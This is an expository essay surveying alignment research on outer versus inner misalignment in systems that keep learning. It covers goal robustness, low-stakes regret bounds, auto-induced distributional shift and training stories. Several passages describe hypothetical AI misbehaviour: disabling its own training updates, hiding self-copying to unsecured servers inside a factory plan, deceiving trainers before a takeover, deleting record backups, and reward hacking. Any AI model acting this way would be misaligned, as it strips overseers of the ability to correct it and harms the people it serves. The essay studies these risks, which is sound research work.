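If the goals are robust, meaning that it takes penalties for many examples of misbehaviour to change them, the rewards during use were not mainly responsible for the failure and the cause must lie earlier. If the goals were easier to change at some earlier stage of training, better rewards at that stage would have prevented the failure, so it is an outer failure in the sense of Framing 2. If the system's inductive biases favoured those goals so strongly that hardly any rewards could have overcome them, it is an inner failure.

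Ngo found it plausible that a penalty could quickly change a very capable system's goals, since such a system should learn quickly from a few examples. But Ngo also found it plausible that the penalty could change what the system believes without changing its goals. The system might learn that people tend to catch this kind of misbehaviour, and still want to misbehave when it won't be caught. Ngo pointed out that humans also learn quickly, yet often keep deeply ingrained goals, such as the desire to survive, through a good deal of negative reinforcement.

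This makes goal robustness hard to measure. Suppose an agent copies customers' data to places where it shouldn't, and stops after ten penalties. The penalties may have changed its goal, or they may have taught it which copying gets noticed, in which case changing the goal would take thousands more. The agent behaves the same under observation either way. To tell which happened, developers would need to test it in situations where it expects not to be caught, or find its goals in its parameters. Ngo hoped that research on the inner workings of networks would eventually answer such questions, but he gives no procedure for counting the corrections needed to change a goal.

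He also asks whether it is still an online outer failure if the goals take 10 gradient steps to change, or 1,000, or 100,000. His main answer is that the concept describes a spectrum and is useful without a boundary. For anyone who wants a boundary, he suggests asking how quickly the system could cause a catastrophe, an idea he took from Paul Christiano.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Christiano helped develop the standard method for learning rewards from human comparisons. In *Low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care instead about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This requires, among other things, that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people.

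He argues that solving outer alignment is enough in such a setting. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining on the new inputs will eventually correct it. Because no small set of decisions matters much, these periods do little harm in total. The system can still have learned the wrong goal at any given moment, but it won't keep that goal long enough to do serious damage.

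The formal version uses three quantities. U_t(y) is the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and then behaves in an aligned way at every later step. The largest difference that a single output can make to this utility is ρ. The latency, k, is the delay before training takes effect, so that a decision at step t + k can draw on all the data up to step t. Christiano's goal is that over T steps, the system's total utility should fall short of an aligned model's by no more than the order of

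ρk√T.

Such a shortfall is known as regret. To see why training on individual decisions can limit it, write y_t for what the system actually outputs and y*_t for what an aligned model would output at the same point. The cost of the decision at step t is U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t). Because U_t assumes aligned behaviour from the next step on, U_t(y_t) is equal to U_(t+1)(y*_(t+1)). When the costs of all the steps are added up, the intermediate terms therefore cancel and leave

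U_0(y*_0) − U_T(y_T),

which is the utility of behaving well throughout minus the utility actually obtained. The long-run shortfall is just the sum of the one-step mistakes, and training can reduce those as they occur.

For example, if ρ = 1, k = 10 and constant factors are ignored, the bound over 10,000 decisions is 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions it is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision, so the bound on the average mistake shrinks the longer the system is in use. But if one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total value at stake, and the bound does not rule out losing all of it.

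The bound is a theorem about convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so that moving downhill always leads towards the lowest value. The losses of neural networks are not convex. Christiano replies that imperfect optimization would hurt the aligned model too, so it is enough to do about as well as the best model that training can find. The standard result also compares the learner with one fixed model, whereas his aligned model can change from step to step. He thinks similar methods would cover that, and that it would also be acceptable to compare the system with the single most capable aligned model at the end of training. The argument at first assumes that people can compute U_t exactly. They can't, because it may take years to find out whether a decision was good, so he settles for doing as well as the aligned model in expectation.

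Low stakes do not make a system safe if the objective is bad. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, the world could still get worse one step at a time, and each retraining would reward the steps that looked good.

### A worked example: fifty steps to an irreversible loss

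When he needs a boundary, Ngo defines an online outer failure as one that happens in a low-stakes setting where better feedback could have changed the system's goals quickly enough to prevent a catastrophe. In an invented example, a company puts an agent in charge of its storage, which includes 50 copies of its only records. The agent has learned the goal of freeing space, and it deletes one copy at each step. After the 50th deletion, the records are permanently lost. A correction is one update in response to a penalized deletion.

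| Corrections needed to change the goal | One correction per deletion | 30 corrections per deletion | One per deletion, but only after the 45th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | In time, after 10 deletions | In time, after 1 deletion | Too late: 5 corrections by the end |
| 1,000 | Too late: 50 by the end | In time, after 34 deletions | Too late: 5 by the end |
| 100,000 | Too late: 50 by the end | Too late: 1,500 by the end | Too late: 5 by the end |

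If each deletion allows one correction, the company can change a goal that needs 10 corrections while 40 copies remain. If all the copies disappear anyway because the company kept rewarding free space and never penalized the deletions, this is an online outer failure. If the goal needs 1,000 corrections, even perfect feedback during use would have provided only 50, so the company has to look for the cause in the agent's earlier rewards or its inductive biases. The same applies to a goal that needs 100,000 corrections, but fixing it during use would take 2,000 corrections per deletion, compared with 20 for the goal that needs 1,000.

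The other columns change the verdict without changing the agent's goal. Training the agent on many variations of each mistake might produce thirty corrections per deletion, enough to change the goal that takes 1,000 corrections in time. A company that notices the problem only after 45 deletions can't change even the most flexible goal in time. A system can make many decisions during such a delay. Cursor's Tab model, for example, handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests between updates. Fifty bad code suggestions in that time do little harm, but fifty deletions would all happen before the first update.

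Ngo's criterion and Christiano's bound also treat this example differently. U_t assumes that the system behaves well from the next step on, so deleting the 49th copy loses very little, because an aligned system would keep the last one. Nearly all of the loss therefore falls on the 50th deletion, which makes ρ as large as the value of the records and the situation high-stakes. *Low vs high stakes alignment*, a short online note, describes the same problem with 100 preconditions for a catastrophe, none of them harmful in itself. It leaves open whether meeting a precondition already counts as harmful or the whole sequence is a high-stakes failure. Ngo's criterion can still treat the case as low-stakes, provided people recognise the early steps as misbehaviour. Deleted backups are easy to recognise as misbehaviour, but steps that look like ordinary work are much harder.

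Ngo thought that goal robustness would usually be easier to use than the distinction between low and high stakes, because judging the stakes requires predicting how AI will affect the wider world. The example suggests that the two are hard to separate, because a developer who knows that a goal needs 1,000 corrections can conclude little without estimating how many steps the harm takes.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses the low-stakes condition directly to outline an argument developers could make that a particular deployment is safe. The argument assumes that an unacceptable outcome would take many bad actions, and relies on online training to keep the system's error rate consistent throughout deployment. According to the paper, both claims fail when the stakes are high. One suggestion for that case is to apply similar training techniques to candidate actions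 before the system carries them out.

### Systems that interfere with their own updates

Counting corrections is informative only if the corrections take effect. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Ngo's post that they would not take effect in the most dangerous systems. He imagined an AI whose plan for a new factory conceals a way for the AI to copy itself to unsecured servers. He thought feedback would hardly matter by that point, because an AI that no longer wanted people to update it would probably modify its own training process so that rewards secretly had no effect on its thinking.

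In the storage example, suppose the goal needs 10 corrections and the agent disables the updates after the fifth. The company can then penalize the other 45 deletions without changing the agent. The agent's goals were easy to change, but it is now perfectly robust even though those goals are the same. Robustness therefore depends partly on what the system can do and what it knows about its training, so a measurement made before release might not hold later. A system could also protect its goals without touching any code by avoiding experiences that would change its desires.

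Ngo's definitions allow for some of this. He says even very good feedback is unlikely to be enough in high-stakes settings, such as those where a system could quickly disable human control over the training setup. He also puts tampering with rewards in a separate category, because neither "outer" nor "inner" seemed quite right for it. He did not expect tampering to be a major reason systems learn bad goals in the first place, since it is complicated enough that mostly already misaligned systems would attempt it. Turner's objection is compatible with that, because it concerns whether people can still correct a bad goal, wherever the goal came from.

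The debate-based safety case has the same gap. It notes that developers may need evidence that the AI agent will not tamper with its deployment, for instance by disabling online training. Online training can't provide that evidence.

In another comment, Oliver Sourbut pointed out that Ngo never used the word "corrigibility". A corrigible system does not resist its developers' attempts to correct it, and ideally helps them. Sourbut wrote that Ngo's account treats updates as something that happens to the AI, whereas corrigibility also concerns how the AI responds to people updating it. Alignment can fail because the updates are too slow or because the system is too incorrigible for people to apply them, and either is worse when harm can happen fast. He connected high stakes with "rapidity", one of the properties listed in his *Un-unpluggability* that make an AI system hard to switch off. A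 system that becomes powerful fast enough leaves people no time to react.

Sourbut points out an assumption in Framing 3. The number of corrections a goal needs is separate from the system's willingness to receive them. A system with very robust bad goals might still let people shut it down, and one with flexible goals might resist changes to them.

### Leike's definition: working out the reward from observations

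Ngo's online definition is about updates to a system's parameters. Leike's *What is inner alignment?* (2022) applies to systems that learn while their parameters stay fixed, by storing information in memory.

The definition builds on meta-reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to learn. Suppose a policy has to find its way through mazes. It gets several attempts at each maze before moving on to a different one, and it remembers one attempt during the next, so it can explore first and then use the route it found. Training adjusts the policy's parameters according to how well it did over all its attempts, which favours policies that adapt quickly. After enough mazes, the policy contains a learning algorithm of its own that can master a new maze without any change to the parameters.

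Leike then removes the rewards that the policy sees during a task, leaving only observations. After all the attempts at a task, the trainers calculate the total reward and use it to update the parameters. Once training has finished, there are no rewards at all. To do well, the policy has to learn which observations go with high reward. In effect, it must contain some representation of the reward function, because it has no other information between attempts about whether it is succeeding. The policy is inner misaligned if this internal reward function does not match the desired one on the tasks it encounters in use.

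Leike illustrates this with a multi-armed bandit, a problem like choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. In this version, each machine, or arm, returns a list of numbers, o, instead of the usual reward. The reward is hidden and equals r = f(o), where f is the same for every bandit. The policy must learn an approximation of f in training and then use it to find the best arm of a bandit it has never seen.

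Suppose o is a single number, with f(o) = o up to 1 and f(o) = 2 − o above 1. In training, every observation lies between 0 and 1, so the network learns that more is better. In use, it is given a bandit with one arm that returns 0.9 and another that returns 1.6. The policy explores both arms, finds which returns the larger number, and keeps pulling that one. It earns 0.4 per pull instead of 0.9. The error is in its internal version of f, which is wrong for numbers that did not occur in training. Its method of exploring works, and f itself has not changed.

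Leike gives an example from the researchers who ran the CoinRun experiment. They trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a red gem and a yellow star, and it consistently went for the star. Leike concedes that it is unreasonable to expect the agent to know which way to generalize, but he worries that such mistakes can lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal competently.

Language models are a familiar example of this setting. When a user types a few examples of a task and asks for another, the model receives observations but no reward, and has to infer what the user wants. Leike also imagines a model trained to play new board games from written rules. If people later describe a game in an unfamiliar way, such as in another language, the model may misunderstand how to win and then plan very well for the wrong result.

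Leike's wording distinguishes inner from outer failures differently than the 2019 definitions do, because it compares the system's internal reward function with the desired one rather than the one used in training. If the trainers used the wrong f and the policy learned it perfectly, that would be an outer failure under the 2019 definitions, but under Leike's, taken literally, it would also be inner misalignment.

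### Can retraining turn the inner problem into an outer one?

Leike thought that simple techniques could solve this problem. If people have a reward function that they trust on the new tasks, they can retrain the policy on those tasks. In the bandit example, they would score an observation of 1.6 as 0.4, and after enough of these scores the policy would learn that f turns downwards above 1. Leike concluded that inner alignment reduces to problems that people already have to solve for outer alignment.

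Leike says the reduction depends on several conditions. One is that people can reliably evaluate the policy's behaviour on the new tasks. A learned reward model doesn't guarantee this. If it was trained only on numbers between 0 and 1, it might also learn that more is better. It would then score 1.6 as 1.6, and retraining would reinforce the mistake. Leike cites earlier experiments with Atari games in which an agent overfitted to a reward model that people didn't update as the task distribution changed.

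People also have to detect that the tasks have changed, so that they know when to stop trusting the policy and the reward function. In high-stakes environments, the policy has to explore safely, avoiding unsafe states in the new tasks before anyone has retrained it.

Safe exploration is a large exception. A policy whose internal reward function is wrong may seek out the states it should avoid, and safe exploration requires it to avoid them before it has been corrected. People can tolerate these early errors when the stakes are low, and Leike's argument then reaches the same conclusion as Christiano's. But when the stakes are high, safe exploration still includes part of the inner alignment problem. Retraining also does little about a deceptive system, which behaves well on the new tasks as long as people can correct it.

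### When a system changes its own data

Leike warns that retraining may be too slow if the system itself is changing the tasks. He had helped to name this problem two years earlier in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a system's inputs that the system's own behaviour causes. For example, a news recommender that predicts what people will click can become more accurate without getting better at predicting, by driving away the users who are hard to predict or by changing what the remaining users like.

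Such shifts can be good. A system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to change its own data by preventing crashes. But the designers of the recommender wanted better predictions about its existing users. Because the system can also improve its measured accuracy by making users easier to predict, Krueger and colleagues call the result a specification problem. They studied when a learning algorithm actually improves its performance by causing such shifts.

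One of their tests is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. At each step it cooperates or defects, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should therefore always defect, even though this averages −1/2 per step and always cooperating averages 0. The experimenters tried to train agents to maximize only the current reward, so that they would have no incentive to change their future circumstances, and took cooperation as a sign that the training had failed.

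With REINFORCE, an ordinary policy-gradient method, the agents defected as intended. The experimenters then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. The reward for each move hadn't changed, but learners that had cooperated earlier now received higher rewards, so they were more likely to be copied. Q-learning agents sometimes failed to learn to defect even without this selection. In three of five runs, they kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its previous move mostly earns 0 when it cooperates and −1/2 when it defects, so cooperating can look about as good as defecting.

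The team also simulated a news recommender in which showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. Some shift in the user base and in users' interests was therefore inevitable. Adding population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also made both shift faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%.

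Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one that changed its environment would leave the benefit to another. This reduced the bad behaviour to nearly normal levels in the simple tests, with some exceptions, but it didn't work in the simulated recommender. Although the experiments are small and the recommender is artificial, they establish that two systems with the same reward can differ in whether they learn to manipulate their own data, depending on the algorithm that trains them. A developer who keeps the most successful of several versions in use may unintentionally be adding this kind of selection.

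In Leike's account, the shift can produce inner misalignment. Suppose his board-game model uses toxic language, and many of its users leave. The users who remain prefer different games, with winning conditions that the model misunderstands, so the model's own behavior has led to its failure. The reward model has to keep up with such changes. If 2% of familiar users change to an unfamiliar type each day, and the developers update the reward model every ten days, about 18% of users are unfamiliar just before an update. At 10% a day, the figure is about 65%, and the developers are then retraining the policy on scores that are mostly guesses. These numbers are invented, but they show why Leike's retraining argument, like Christiano's, is partly about speed.

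### What the definitions cover

| Case | Ngo's online definition | Leike's definition and retraining argument |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Fixed reward, learning never ends | Applies | Applies |
| (b) People revise the reward over time | Applies | Applies if people retrain after each revision |
| (c) The reward is learned from people during use | Applies, unless the system changes what people want | Applies if the reward model keeps up |
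| (d) The system sets its own goals | Applies only if people can still reward and penalize it | Does not apply |

Ngo's definition deals best with case (b). By its standard, the invalid tool calls of Cursor's coding agent were an online outer failure, since the remedy was a better reward during use. This holds whichever of the two rules the agent should have matched. By the same reasoning, robust goals are not always bad, because goals that resist good feedback also resist bad feedback, such as the thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. But a system with robust goals that matched its developers' wishes in May will be slow to adapt if those wishes change in June.

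Leike's definition fits case (b) less well, because he describes changes in the tasks and not in the reward function. Suppose that an arm returning 0.8 used to be worth 0.8, and that people now decide it is worth 0.2. The observations are the same as before, so a detector for unfamiliar data will not flag anything. The developers know that they changed their minds and can retrain the policy, but a policy that relies on its internal reward function cannot detect the change from the observations alone.

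Case (c) is difficult for both definitions when the system influences the people who judge it. Ngo measures goals against human preferences, and Leike measures the internal reward function against the desired one. A system that makes people easier to please changes the standard it is judged by as well as its score. Ngo considers counting manipulation of supervisors as a kind of tampering, but decides it is similar enough to other misbehaviour to handle in the usual way. That works if people can say what they wanted before the manipulation began.

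In case (d), Leike's definition can't be applied unless people supply a desired reward function to compare with the one inside the system. Ngo's question about better rewards also has no answer if the system produces all its own rewards. If people can still give the system some rewards and penalties, they can ask how many corrections it would take to change a goal it chose for itself.

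## 2022 and 2023: the case for dropping the split

Ngo and Leike had tried to make the split between outer and inner alignment more precise. Within a year, Rohin Shah and Alex Turner each argued that researchers would mostly do better without it. Shah thought people could not apply the terms consistently to actual failures. Turner thought the terms led people towards a plan that was both very hard to carry out and unnecessary. Both arguments have consequences for systems that keep learning, though neither Shah nor Turner wrote mainly about them.

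### Shah's quiz

Shah had asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers to classify two failures. In both, an AI system writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers check each request and merge it if it is useful, and the system earns a reward for each merge. They never misjudge a request during training. Once the system is in use, it builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements.

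In the second scenario, the system had also noticed it was in training. It wrote useful requests to trick the programmers and was already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Most of the researchers called the first scenario an outer failure, and almost all called the second an inner failure. Shah pointed out that these answers conflict, because the second scenario is just the first with more information. If the second is clearly an inner failure, the first must be either inner or ambiguous.

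The quiz is weak evidence of lasting confusion. People changed their minds quickly after further discussion, and Shah was much less confident that they would be confused given time to think. A commenter suggested that people who answered "outer" to the first question expected the second answer to be "inner". Someone could also give both answers consistently by treating the first as a guess and revising it given the new information, though Shah doubted that many had done so. Most failures involve both the training process and what the system is thinking, and Shah suspected that people say "outer" when a story describes the former and "inner" when it describes the latter.

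### The reward nobody gave

One way to classify failures more carefully is to compare three objectives: the ideal objective the designers have in mind, the design objective they build the system with, and the objective revealed by the system's behaviour. An outer failure is a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives, and an inner failure is a mismatch between the design objective and the revealed one.

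Shah objected that people can know exactly what happened in the pull-request case and still not know what the design objective was. If it was how well a request implements the feature, as judged by a programmer, the print statements score badly and the failure is inner. If it was the probability that a programmer merges the request, the farms score very well and the failure is outer. Both objectives fit every reward that the programmers gave.

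No programmer reviewed requests on a farm during training, so we have to decide what reward the programmers would have given there. We could imagine the original programmers reading the print statements at their desks, or imagine them as prisoners. CoinRun doesn't have this problem because its reward is a line of code.

One commenter replied that people can often find out what the reward would have been by running the reward function or asking the labelers. The commenter still objected to classifying failures this way, because a reward for a situation that never came up in training had no influence on the system and so can't explain what the system does. Shah agreed that this was another good reason for scepticism.

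The problem gets worse when the reward changes. Suppose a company rewards any useful pull request until June, then only those that include tests. In July the agent gets a new kind of task and submits working code without tests. To say whether the design objective favoured this, someone has to choose between the old rule and the new one, and also imagine how a reviewer would have judged the code. A rule with ten versions can give ten different answers for each new situation. The reviewers' standards may have changed too, perhaps because they have spent months reading the agent's code.

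### Choosing a moment in endless training

Shah also considered a definition based on generalization, which needs no rewards for situations that never arose. A failure is outer if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and inner if that feedback was good but the system still generalized badly. This definition also helps developers choose a remedy, since they can fix the feedback after an outer failure and add more varied training data after an inner one.

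The verdict still depends on what "good feedback" means. If it means rewarding good outputs and not bad ones, both pull-request scenarios are inner failures. But if it means rewarding good outputs only when the system produced them for the right reasons, the second scenario becomes an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded requests that the system wrote to trick them. The first scenario becomes ambiguous, since it doesn't specify the system's reasons. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo suggested asking what primarily caused the failure. Shah thought this was a general improvement, but that failures often have no single root cause.

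Another commenter asked about a catastrophe that happens while the system is still training. Shah answered that one can extend the definition to online learning by choosing a moment and treating everything the system has received gradient updates on by then as training data and everything afterwards as test data. For a catastrophe, he would choose the moment when the system starts to carry out its plan. Shah and his colleagues had divided the continuous experience of the Tree Gridworld agent in much the same way.

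The commenter pointed out that every input after the chosen moment might match an earlier one, with good feedback throughout. The failure would then not involve generalizing to new inputs. Shah agreed that the name would be misleading in that case, but said that the definition would still give an answer and that he didn't expect the case to come up.

Similar cases are easy to find once the reward can change. Suppose a shop's AI agent handles 100 refund requests a day from customers without receipts. For the first 60 days, the shop wants the agent to pay these refunds and rewards it for doing so. From day 61, the shop requires a receipt and penalizes the agent for each refund it pays without one, but the agent keeps paying them.

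| End of day | Payments rewarded under the old rule | Payments penalized under the new rule | Share of feedback that is wrong by the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 70 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 86% |
| 120 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 600 | 6,000 | 54,000 | 10% |

If the chosen moment is the end of day 60, all the earlier feedback was good by the rule in force at the time, so the first payment on day 61 is an inner failure. Yet the agent is doing exactly what the shop had rewarded on identical requests. By the new rule, all 6,000 rewards were bad, so the payment is an outer failure, although nobody at the shop had made a mistake.

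If the shop judges by the new rule and chooses later moments, the same behaviour gradually changes from an outer failure to an inner one. Shah saw this kind of difficulty even with fixed rewards, and asked how many pieces of bad feedback it takes for a failure to count as outer.

The shop could avoid much of the trouble by showing the agent the current refund policy with every request. A request that comes with the new policy is then a new input, and the old rewards remain correct for the old policy. If the agent ignores the new policy, it has generalized badly, and the shop can train it on a wider range of policies. Shah's extension therefore works for a changing reward if the system can see what has changed, but works less well if the change is only in the reviewers' minds.

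### Turner's argument against a perfect objective

*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner, 2022) criticizes a plan for alignment in which developers write a loss function that captures what they want very closely, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about optimizing that function. Turner thinks every step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

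Turner's main example is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. Suppose its developers make it care about how many diamonds a grader expects from each plan. If some plan fools the grader into expecting more diamonds than it expects from any plan that would really make them, the AI prefers the misleading plan. A very capable AI would look for such plans, so the grader would have to be right about every plan the AI could think of. He is 95% confident that any such objective has errors of this kind. He would rather have an AI that cares about diamonds themselves, because it would have no reason to look for errors in the grader.

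He does not think developers need a perfect reward to produce such an AI. He compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. For example, someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't particularly want a dog that lifts its paws, but the treat makes the next stage of training possible.

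The update rule that Hubinger wrote in 2020 shows why reward is only a cause of changes to the parameters. Suppose an agent can go left or right. It goes right and gets a reward of 1, which makes it more likely to go right again. If one reward rule gives 0 for going left and another gives 5, the update is the same under both, because the agent didn't go left. The rules affect the agent differently only when it does go left, which it is now less likely to do.

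Turner makes a similar point about a person who likes candy and resolves never to see a dentist, and so never experiences the rewards or penalties of a visit. Hubinger's definition of outer alignment assumes unlimited data. Turner finds it unclear what unlimited data means in reinforcement learning, because a system's future data depend on what it has already learned to do.

Turner cites human beings as evidence that good values can come from an imperfect reward. The brain has circuits that reward people for things like eating sugar, but people do not simply try to maximize the output of those circuits. For example, a soldier may throw himself on a grenade to save his friends. Turner also describes a woman who had an electrode in her brain for chronic pain, found the stimulation pleasurable, and neglected her family to spend whole days on it. He argues that values such as altruism are inner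 alignment failures by the standard of the reward circuits, and that human values have only ever arisen through such failures.

He estimates this evidence at about one bit against the split, meaning that what we see in people is about twice as likely if inner "failures" are a good way to produce human values than if inner alignment is. This is a modest claim, and even if it is right, developers still have to find out which rewards would produce such values in a machine.

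### What counts as a training error?

In an appendix, Turner discusses rewards that change, using the example of a network that learns to play Pac-Man. The network has no access to the reward function, so its programmers could overwrite the function after one update and restore it before the next without changing the network. He therefore advises people to "ask what cognition the sequence of reward-events entrains into the network" rather than whether the reward function is stationary, meaning fixed over time.

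Dropping the split avoids the problem of choosing which reward rule a system was supposed to match. Two identical systems that have the same experiences and receive the same rewards end up with the same parameters, even if one system's rewards came from a single rule and the other's came from ten successive rules. Changing the reward may even be good practice. For example, once a dog reliably lifts its paws for a treat, the trainer does better to withhold the treat until it stands up.

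But it also means that a reward isn't an error just because it differs from what people ultimately want. The treat for lifted paws is useful early on and may hold the dog back later. And a reward that follows the developers' rules exactly can do harm. Turner imagines an AI that already cares about people. Its developers test it with situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, one of which makes it believe that someone outside the lab is dying. It leaves the lab without permission to go and help, and the developers penalize it for leaving. The update makes it less likely to help people in future, and so less aligned.

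On this view, a training error is an update that makes the system's values worse, and whether a reward causes one depends on the system's values and beliefs when the reward arrives. An experiment Turner later worked on supports part of this. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) had a model write answers under one prompt and then trained it on those answers under a different prompt. Although the outcome labels were perfect, the training could make the model exploit flaws in its tasks more often, even when the training and test tasks came from the same distribution. This result casts doubt on the common belief that a model exploits such flaws only if a faulty reward taught it to.

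One explanation is that the training reinforced the reasoning behind the answers as well as the answers. Azarbal and colleagues found a mention of a test case in 50% of the reasoning traces and a stated intention to pass the tests in 32%. They changed the prompts deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training, but it shows that rewarding outcomes correctly is not enough to rule out a training error in Turner's sense.

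Such errors are hard for developers to detect. A company can check a reward against its current policy, but it can check an update against a system's values only if it knows what the update did. Turner himself says the main unsolved problem is predicting how rewards shape an AI's values. A reader who reviewed his essay agreed that loss functions don't directly determine an AI's goals, but concluded that this makes alignment harder because people have less control than they thought. The objection is especially serious for a system that never stops learning, since its developers need to predict the effects of new rewards for as long as the system is in use.

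Turner thinks rewards matter less late in training. By then, he argues, a superintelligent AI could set its learning rate to zero if it didn't want further updates, or choose its own rewards if it did. He therefore tentatively suggests that developers concentrate on the early and middle stages. His argument doesn't apply to a system like Cursor's Tab model, which can't control its own training and can learn bad behavior from its latest rewards.

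### Replies from defenders of the split

Hubinger had already conceded part of Turner's case, saying that "our biggest mistake" in choosing the terms was to take for granted a plan in which developers write a loss function that is good to optimize and train a model to optimize it. But he disagreed with Turner about how much the quality of the reward matters. They discussed an AI that finds gold coins in mazes while a person watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button. An AI could fool this person with a fake video of the room. Turner argued that this wouldn't matter if the training had produced an AI that wanted gold coins. In a dialogue that Turner wrote and Hubinger approved as a reasonable representation of his views, Hubinger agreed in principle. But he expected that developers would in practice need more reward data to rule out an AI that wanted silver coins too, and possibly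 to discourage deception.

Turner accepts that it is sometimes fine to think of training as optimizing for reward. In chess, where a program can check who won, he would simply reward winning. He cites Shah, who compares this way of thinking to Newtonian mechanics, which is easier to use than quantum mechanics but less accurate.

A commenter on a later discussion of the terms offered another defence, which distinguished outer and inner misalignment as threats from outer and inner alignment as parts of a plan. Inner misalignment, as a threat, is a catastrophe that happens because an AI pursues bad objectives, whether or not its rewards were faulty. People can protect themselves against this without solving inner alignment, for instance through AI control, which tries to keep even a misaligned system from doing serious harm. Outer alignment, as part of a plan, requires only that things go well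 if this particular AI, with its actual abilities, maximizes its reward.

That answers much of Turner's complaint about the diamond grader, which no longer has to judge every imaginable plan correctly. But a system that keeps learning may become more capable, so a grader that works now may not be good enough later. Turner rejects the idea of improving the grader as the system improves, because at each stage the grader would still have to judge correctly every plan the system is smart enough to consider.

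Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defended the terms for rewards that depend only on a system's external behaviour. Another commenter thought the confusion came from applying them to narrow systems. A reward for good answers seems correct for a question-answering system, and people don't expect to have to add a penalty for kidnapping. The commenter proposed deciding beforehand what the reward function and the training process are each responsible for. The shop could do this for its refund agent. Reviewers might be responsible for applying the current policy correctly, and the engineers for ensuring the agent adapts to a new policy within, say, 50 updates. The shop would then know what to fix, although this wouldn't reveal the agent's goals.

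### Shah's plan and Hubinger's training stories

Shah would keep the labels for a few clear cases such as CoinRun. Otherwise, he thought the ideas behind them were more useful for planning how to build an aligned system than for classifying failures. In his plan, developers decide what counts as good feedback, create a process that gives it, look for new situations in which the system would act badly, and fix the problems they find, for example by adding those situations to the training. Even here, he would avoid the words "outer" and "inner" and talk about things like the quality of the feedback and what the system knows that its overseers don't.

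This plan can be repeated indefinitely for a system that never stops learning. Whenever a company changes its policy, it has to decide again what counts as good feedback. The search for new situations is the hardest part to repeat, because it has to find them before the system does. Real use will supply new situations without any search, but the system will already have acted in them.

Hubinger proposed a more general format called a training story. *Notes on "How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?"* (2023) explains its two main parts. The training goal describes how the desired model works inside and why any model like that would be safe and good at its task. The training rationale explains why training should produce such a model. It covers the constraints any resulting model must satisfy and the reasons to expect the desired model rather than others that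 also satisfy them.

A simple training story is that an image classifier will learn to recognize cats with the same visual cues that people use. This is specific enough for evidence to show it is wrong, and later evidence suggests that such classifiers diverge from human vision. A training story can include the old plan of writing a good objective and getting a model to optimize it, but it doesn't have to. The goal might instead be a model that only makes predictions, or one that lets people correct it.

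Hubinger defined the training setup as everything done before the model is released or can otherwise meaningfully affect the world. The notes objected that a model might affect the world before its training is meant to end, and gave "all of continual learning" as an example. They also asked whether a training story should explain why nothing bad will happen along the way.

A training story for a system that never stops training could be written as a proof by induction. Let S be the set of models that meet the training goal. Developers would have to show that the first version they release is in S, and that if the version at step t is in S, the version at step t + 1 will be too, for any data and rewards it might receive.

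The second part is very demanding. If each update independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking the model out of S, the chance that the model is never outside S during 10,000 updates is only about 37%. A system updated every two hours would reach 10,000 updates in a little over two years. If developers test each new version before release and catch 99% of those that have left S, the chance rises to about 99%.

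*A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories* describes a proposal with repeated checks of this kind. Developers train a model to imitate a person who can consult the model and use tools to inspect its internal workings. At intervals, this person uses the same help to judge whether the model is safe enough to continue training, and developers discard models that fail. The main limitation, according to the distillation, is that the inspection tools are not yet good enough. For a continual learner, such checks would have to keep working as the model changes and finish before each new version could do serious harm.

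The training goal also has to still apply when people change what they want. "Follows the shop's current policy" would still apply after the shop changed its refund policy, unlike "pays refunds without receipts". The notes mention robust instruction-following as a possible training goal, which would let the shop revise its rewards without writing a new training story. The rationale still has to explain why the agent would learn to follow the policy and not just to do what the policy has required so far. The two behaviors earn the same reward until the policy changes, just as going right and getting the coin did in CoinRun. The shop could make them earn different rewards by training the agent on many different policies before it needs to change the real one.

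## 2016 to 2024: formal models of rewards that change

Shah and Turner both saw reasons to avoid asking which reward a system was supposed to match. Anyone building a mathematical model of changing rewards has to answer that question, because a theorem about good behaviour needs an exact standard of what is good. In the 2019 definitions, that standard is whatever is optimal for the base objective. The models replace it with different standards, depending on whether the reward changes by itself, because of what the system does, or because the system picks its own goals.

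### The best learner in place of the best policy

A system that never stops learning has no final policy to compare with an optimal one, so *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) compares whole learning algorithms. It treats an agent as a function λ that takes a history, meaning everything the agent has done and observed so far, and gives a probability for each action. The agent therefore includes its own method of learning, and two copies of a program that have learned different things from different experiences are still the same agent.

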